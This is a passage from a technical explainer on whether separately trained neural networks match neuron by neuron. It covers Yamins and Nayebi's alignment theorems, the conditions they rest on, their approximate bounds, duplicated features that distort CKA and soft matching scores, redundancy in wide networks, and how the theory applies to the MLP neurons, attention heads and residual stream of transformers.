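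If A and B are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, the main theorem guarantees a partner in B for every neuron of A that the task uses. A ReLU neuron counts as used if the inputs fall on both sides of its switching point (z = 0), the next layer gives it a nonzero weight, and no other neuron in its layer switches on exactly the same inputs. The neurons in B must meet the same conditions.

Two neurons are enough to show how the proof works. Let z₁ and z₂ be their values in A before the ReLU, and let w be the weights that connect neuron 1 to the next layer. We choose a point where z₁ = 0 and z₂ ≠ 0.

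1. Near this point, the second ReLU either outputs zero or passes z₂ on unchanged, so its contribution has no kink. The first contributes nothing on one side of the line z₁ = 0 and wz₁ on the other. The slope of A's next layer therefore jumps by w at the line.
2. The next layers are weakly aligned, so B's next layer is an affine map of A's. This map turns the jump w into Tw for some matrix T. Tw is not zero, because the map never merges two points, so B's next layer has a kink on the same line.
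3. The current layers are weakly aligned too, so each neuron's value in B before the ReLU is an affine function of z₁ and z₂. B's next layer can only have a kink where one of these functions is zero. Some neuron k in B must therefore switch along a stretch of the line z₁ = 0.
4. Two nonconstant affine functions that are zero on the same line are multiples of each other, so zᴮₖ = αz₁.

A rotation fails this test at the second layer. Suppose B's values are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The two layers are weakly aligned, but A's ReLUs switch between off and on along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while B's switch along the diagonals z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂. At (0, 1), A's next layer has a kink and B's does not, so no affine map of the required kind connects the next layers. The intertwiner groups rule out the same rotation within one network, and the theorem extends the idea to two networks with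 different weights.

The proof for softplus networks uses curvature instead of kinks, because softplus has none. It restricts the function to a straight line, where every neuron adds a bump of curvature, and separates the bumps by their Fourier transforms.

For ReLU networks, the factor α can be negative, so strongly aligned neurons can respond very differently. For example, suppose network A takes inputs in a plane and has three neurons with weight vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, whose outputs the next layer adds up. Network B is the same except that the three weight vectors are reversed. Because ReLU(t) = ReLU(−t) + t and the three values of t sum to zero, both networks compute the same function. They are strongly aligned with α = −1, although a neuron and its partner are never active on the same input. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the best one-to-one matching of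 the ReLU outputs has an average correlation of only about 0.34. The conditions for softplus networks exclude such cases.

### How many neurons a task needs

The theorem counts only used neurons because of cases like the earlier pair of four-neuron networks that return their input unchanged. The two networks are weakly aligned at both layers, but none of their neurons match. The theorem doesn't apply to them because ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) switch at the same place, and their kinks cancel when the next layer subtracts one from the other. Returning the input requires no nonlinearity, so the task doesn't constrain the neurons.

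Yamins and Nayebi use this idea to define the difficulty of a task. For a given architecture, m is the smallest number of used neurons in a layer with which a network can reach a loss of at most ε. If network A reaches that loss and has d neurons in the layer, the theorem guarantees that

share of A's neurons with a partner ≥ m/d.

If a task needs at least 400 used neurons in a layer of 500, at least 80% of the layer's neurons have partners. If it needs only 20, the theorem guarantees partners for just 4% of the layer. More may match, because A may use more than 20 neurons and the theorem covers every neuron it uses.

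Nobody has measured m for a realistic network. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra neurons are useful. This evidence is indirect, because a larger model can improve without needing most of the neurons in any particular layer. m is a minimum over all networks with the same architecture, and other layers may be able to take over some of that layer's computation. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m by pruning neurons or by retraining with a narrower layer.

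### When agreement is only approximate

Separately trained networks never agree exactly, so the theory also has an approximate version. Let ω and ω′ be the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at the two layers. Two neurons count as aligned if their similarity, which is 1 for an exact match, reaches a threshold θ below 1. Then

share aligned ≥ m/d − (‖Wᴮ‖ω + ω′)² / (κ²d),

where ‖Wᴮ‖ is the largest factor by which B's next weight matrix can stretch a vector, and κ is a positive constant that depends on θ and on the set of networks under comparison. As the errors shrink to zero, every neuron that the task requires eventually finds a partner.

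However, the proof shows only that κ is positive, and Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate it for any architecture. Suppose the expression in brackets equals 5. If κ is 1, at most 25 of the required neurons can fail to match. If κ is 0.1, the limit is 2,500, which is no guarantee for most layers. So we cannot yet use the accuracy of a linear fit between two real layers to calculate how many neurons must match.

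A high CKA does not remove this problem. Yamins and Nayebi prove that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees an accurate linear fit, but weak neurons without a counterpart, like those in the noise pair, hardly affect either the CKA or the error of the fit. How close to 1 the CKA must be depends on the weakest neuron that the task uses.

### Alignment that spreads upstream

The first theorem requires agreement at two layers. A second theorem requires it only at a late layer, such as the output, and implies that every earlier layer in the compared stretch is strongly aligned. Its main extra condition is that both networks are minimal, meaning roughly that each neuron in a layer has a nonlinear effect distinguishable from those of the others.

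The proof works backwards through the layers. If two networks agree at one layer, both compute the same function there as a weighted sum of ReLUs or softpluses applied to the previous layer's values. Yamins and Nayebi show that, for minimal networks, two such sums can almost never be equal unless they contain the same terms. The previous layers must therefore match neuron by neuron, and the same argument then applies to the layer before. ChatGPT-5.5-Pro supplied some of the key ideas, including the right definition of minimality for softplus networks, and Yamins and Nayebi verified the final proofs.

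"Almost never" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being exceptional. Trained weights are not drawn at random, however, and training could favour exceptional networks. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this but leave the question open.

Errors can also grow on the way back. If e is the error at the late layer, the approximate theorem guarantees that

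share aligned ≥ 1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d),

where L is the product of one factor per layer, which limits how much the error can grow in each step back. Suppose e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 500 and every factor is 2. One layer back, at most 0.8% of the neurons can miss the threshold. Ten layers back, L² is about a million, and the formula gives no guarantee.

Agreement at the output is also a stronger condition than success on the same task. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six solutions in two families. All six are correct on the four possible inputs, but the two families compute different functions on the rest of the plane, and their tables of similarities between inputs are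 almost uncorrelated. The upstream theorem doesn't apply to two networks from different families, because it requires agreement over a continuous region of inputs. Two image classifiers with the same accuracy are even further from meeting this requirement, since they also disagree on some of the test images.

### Before and after each nonlinearity

The main evidence Yamins and Nayebi cite for the upstream effect comes from *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025). Thobani and colleagues trained several copies of a network based on AlexNet, with softplus nonlinearities and added noise. The copies differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. The researchers recorded each network's responses to 10,000 images. For each pair of networks, they fitted a linear map from one network's responses to the other's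 on 80% of the images and tested its predictions on the rest.

Before each nonlinearity, the two networks were close to linearly related at every layer. After the nonlinearity, the linear map predicted only moderately well, especially in the middle layers. Agreement then returned before the next nonlinearity, an alternation that Thobani and colleagues compare to a zip.

They confirmed that the nonlinearity was responsible by undoing the softplus, applying a linear map, and applying the softplus again. This predicted the outputs substantially better than a linear map alone. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did little better, so there was probably not much predictable variation left.

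The networks agree almost linearly before each nonlinearity, as the first theorem assumes, and this agreement returns at every layer, as the second would lead one to expect. But the drop after the nonlinearity shows that many neurons in these networks had no close partner, contrary to the conclusion that neurons match. If every softplus neuron had an exact partner, the two would have equal values before the softplus and therefore equal outputs after it, so a linear map would predict as well after the nonlinearity as before.

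Results with Khosla and Williams's soft matching support the same conclusion. Thobani and colleagues used it to predict each neuron's response from its matched partners, and it predicted worse than the linear map. It also came last on recordings from the visual cortex of 31 mice. On human brain scans, even linear maps predicted less well when they could use only a few measurements from the other person.

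Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the drop occurs because neurons mix information shared by all training runs with variation specific to one run, and the next layer's weights then remove that variation. This would explain the whole pattern. It also means that the agreement in these networks was not exact enough to make most neurons match. Thobani and colleagues expect the best description to lie between the two extremes, with linear maps that mix neurons only within certain subspaces. These subspaces resemble the small groups of corresponding neurons that Li and colleagues inferred in early layers.

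Yamins and Nayebi cite separate evidence that harder tasks produce more similar solutions. Ann Huang and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and found that harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more similar between training runs but their weights more different.

### Copies of the same feature

Under strong alignment, each distinct feature counts once, no matter how many neurons represent it. Most similarity scores depend on that number, so they can be low even when the theorem's conclusion holds.

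Suppose a and b are uncorrelated response patterns of length 1. Network A has M neurons with pattern a and one with pattern b, while network B has one neuron with a and M with b. The two networks can compute the same function, because the next layer can divide each feature's weight equally among its copies.

Both layers span the same two patterns, so both canonical correlations are 1. For linear CKA, the tables of similarities between inputs are M·aaᵀ + bbᵀ and aaᵀ + M·bbᵀ. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives M + M = 2M, and each table has a squared norm of M² + 1. Therefore

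linear CKA = 2M / (M² + 1).

For soft matching, the layers have equal widths, so the best plan is a one-to-one matching. It can pair one a with an a and one b with a b. The other M − 1 pairs join an a to a b, with a correlation of zero. Therefore

soft matching score = 2 / (M + 1).

| Copies (M) | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Soft matching | Semi-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
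| 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

The copies do not affect CCA, a population measure, or semi-matching, a neuron measure. They push CKA and soft matching, also one of each kind, towards zero. A low soft matching score therefore does not prove that strong alignment has failed.

Yamins and Nayebi propose merging the copies and putting the remaining neurons on a common scale before computing CKA. Both layers in the example then become [a, b], and their CKA is 1. They prove that the corrected CKA is always 1 under exact weak alignment if the neurons meet the theorem's conditions. Applying this to trained networks requires choosing how similar two neurons must be to count as copies, and the score will depend on that choice.

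Yamins and Nayebi also predict that, among networks that perform well, linear regression should track behaviour better than CKA does, because regression ignores duplicate neurons and the scale of each neuron. Bo and colleagues found the opposite when they compared image models. Yamins and Nayebi reply that many of those models were untrained or performed poorly, so the theory does not cover them. Repeating the comparison with only well-trained models would test the prediction.

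### Wide networks and redundancy

Wide trained networks are a difficult case for the theory, because the matched correlations that Brown and colleagues measured did not rise with width. This does not contradict the theorem, since widening a layer does not make the task harder. If a task needs 64 neurons, the guaranteed share is 100% in a layer of 64 but only about 3% in a layer of 2,048, so the theorem may hold for wide networks but be too weak to be informative.

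Theiss and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and extra neurons, and analysed the known ways to change the weights without changing the function. All of these affect the hidden layer only by adding features whose effects on the output cancel, duplicating features, rescaling features, or reversing one of these operations. For ReLU networks, the table of similarities between inputs then splits into a part from features that the function requires and a part from features that could be removed.

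Theiss and colleagues compared a network's table with a fixed reference table, such as one from brain recordings, by correlating the entries. Among networks that compute the same function, the range of possible scores grows with width up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If there are no more test images than input pixels, the range at this limit generally extends from almost −1 to almost 1, whatever the reference. For 100 images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach the limit. The study showed that such networks exist, but not that training finds them.

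Theiss and colleagues conclude that the contravariance principle need not hold for networks with spare capacity. In practice, developers use larger models for harder tasks, so the set of possible solutions may not shrink as tasks get harder. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the required features still obey their theorem. They also point out that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the neurons in a layer.

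Training might remove some of this freedom. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, all networks that compute a given function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same table of similarities, whatever their width. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes networks toward this minimum.

But a minimal sum of squares does not fix the number of copies. Replacing a ReLU neuron with M copies, each with its incoming and outgoing weights divided by √M, leaves the function, the sum of squared weights and the similarity table unchanged. If the copies in the earlier example are scaled this way, linear CKA rises to 1 for every M. The soft matching score remains 2/(M + 1), because correlations do not depend on scale. The preference for small weights can therefore make two networks agree as populations without making their neurons match one to one.

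Whether a network is free of redundancy also depends on the individual network. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) notes that some ReLU networks allow only two kinds of weight changes that preserve the function, which are reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. Other networks have hidden symmetries, meaning additional changes that preserve the function. The paper proves that networks without hidden symmetries exist in every architecture in which no layer is narrower than the input. The ideal case is therefore possible in those architectures, but the proof does not show that training usually reaches it.

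### Transformers

The theory covers two parts of a transformer. One is the hidden neurons of its MLP blocks (the feed-forward steps), which have their own nonlinearities. If two models are weakly aligned at the input and output of such a block, the argument about kinks still applies, so every used hidden neuron in one model has a partner in the other.

An attention head has no neuron axes to match, because the individual coordinates of its query and key matrices, Q and K, are arbitrary. The head compares tokens through the product QKᵀ, which stays the same if Q is replaced by QR and K by K(R⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix R. Whole heads can still be matched by their attention patterns (how much each token attends to the others) and their outputs. The theorem for heads also requires that no group of heads in one model together compute what a single head computes in the other.

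The residual stream has no such parts to match. In an idealized transformer without normalization, one can multiply the stream by any invertible matrix R and change the surrounding weights to compensate. The original and transformed streams are then exactly weakly aligned, since xᴮ = Rxᴬ, but for almost every R none of their coordinates match. This is consistent with the random rotations that McCann found between separately trained models.

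Weak alignment can still spread to earlier blocks through the residual stream. Each block adds its output to the stream, so if the nonlinear parts of two blocks match, subtracting them recovers the relation between the blocks' inputs. LayerNorm can interfere with this. Yamins and Nayebi construct two blocks with identical outputs whose inputs are not related by any affine map, though they argue that such cases are exceptional.

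They use the distinction to explain why Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla found little evidence of special axes in vision transformers. Those three compared coordinates of the residual stream, where the theory predicts no agreement between neurons. On this account, matches should appear in the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks.

The evidence from language models is not encouraging so far. Gurnee and colleagues searched exactly these hidden neurons in GPT-2 and found few universal ones. GPT-2 uses GELU, to which Yamins and Nayebi expect their results to extend. Bali and colleagues matched attention heads between training runs and found that, in one small model, the matched heads were less alike in the fifth layer than in the first. Both results are compatible with the theorems if the models have redundant parts or are only loosely aligned, but they suggest that the theorems' conditions do not hold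 closely in ordinary language models.
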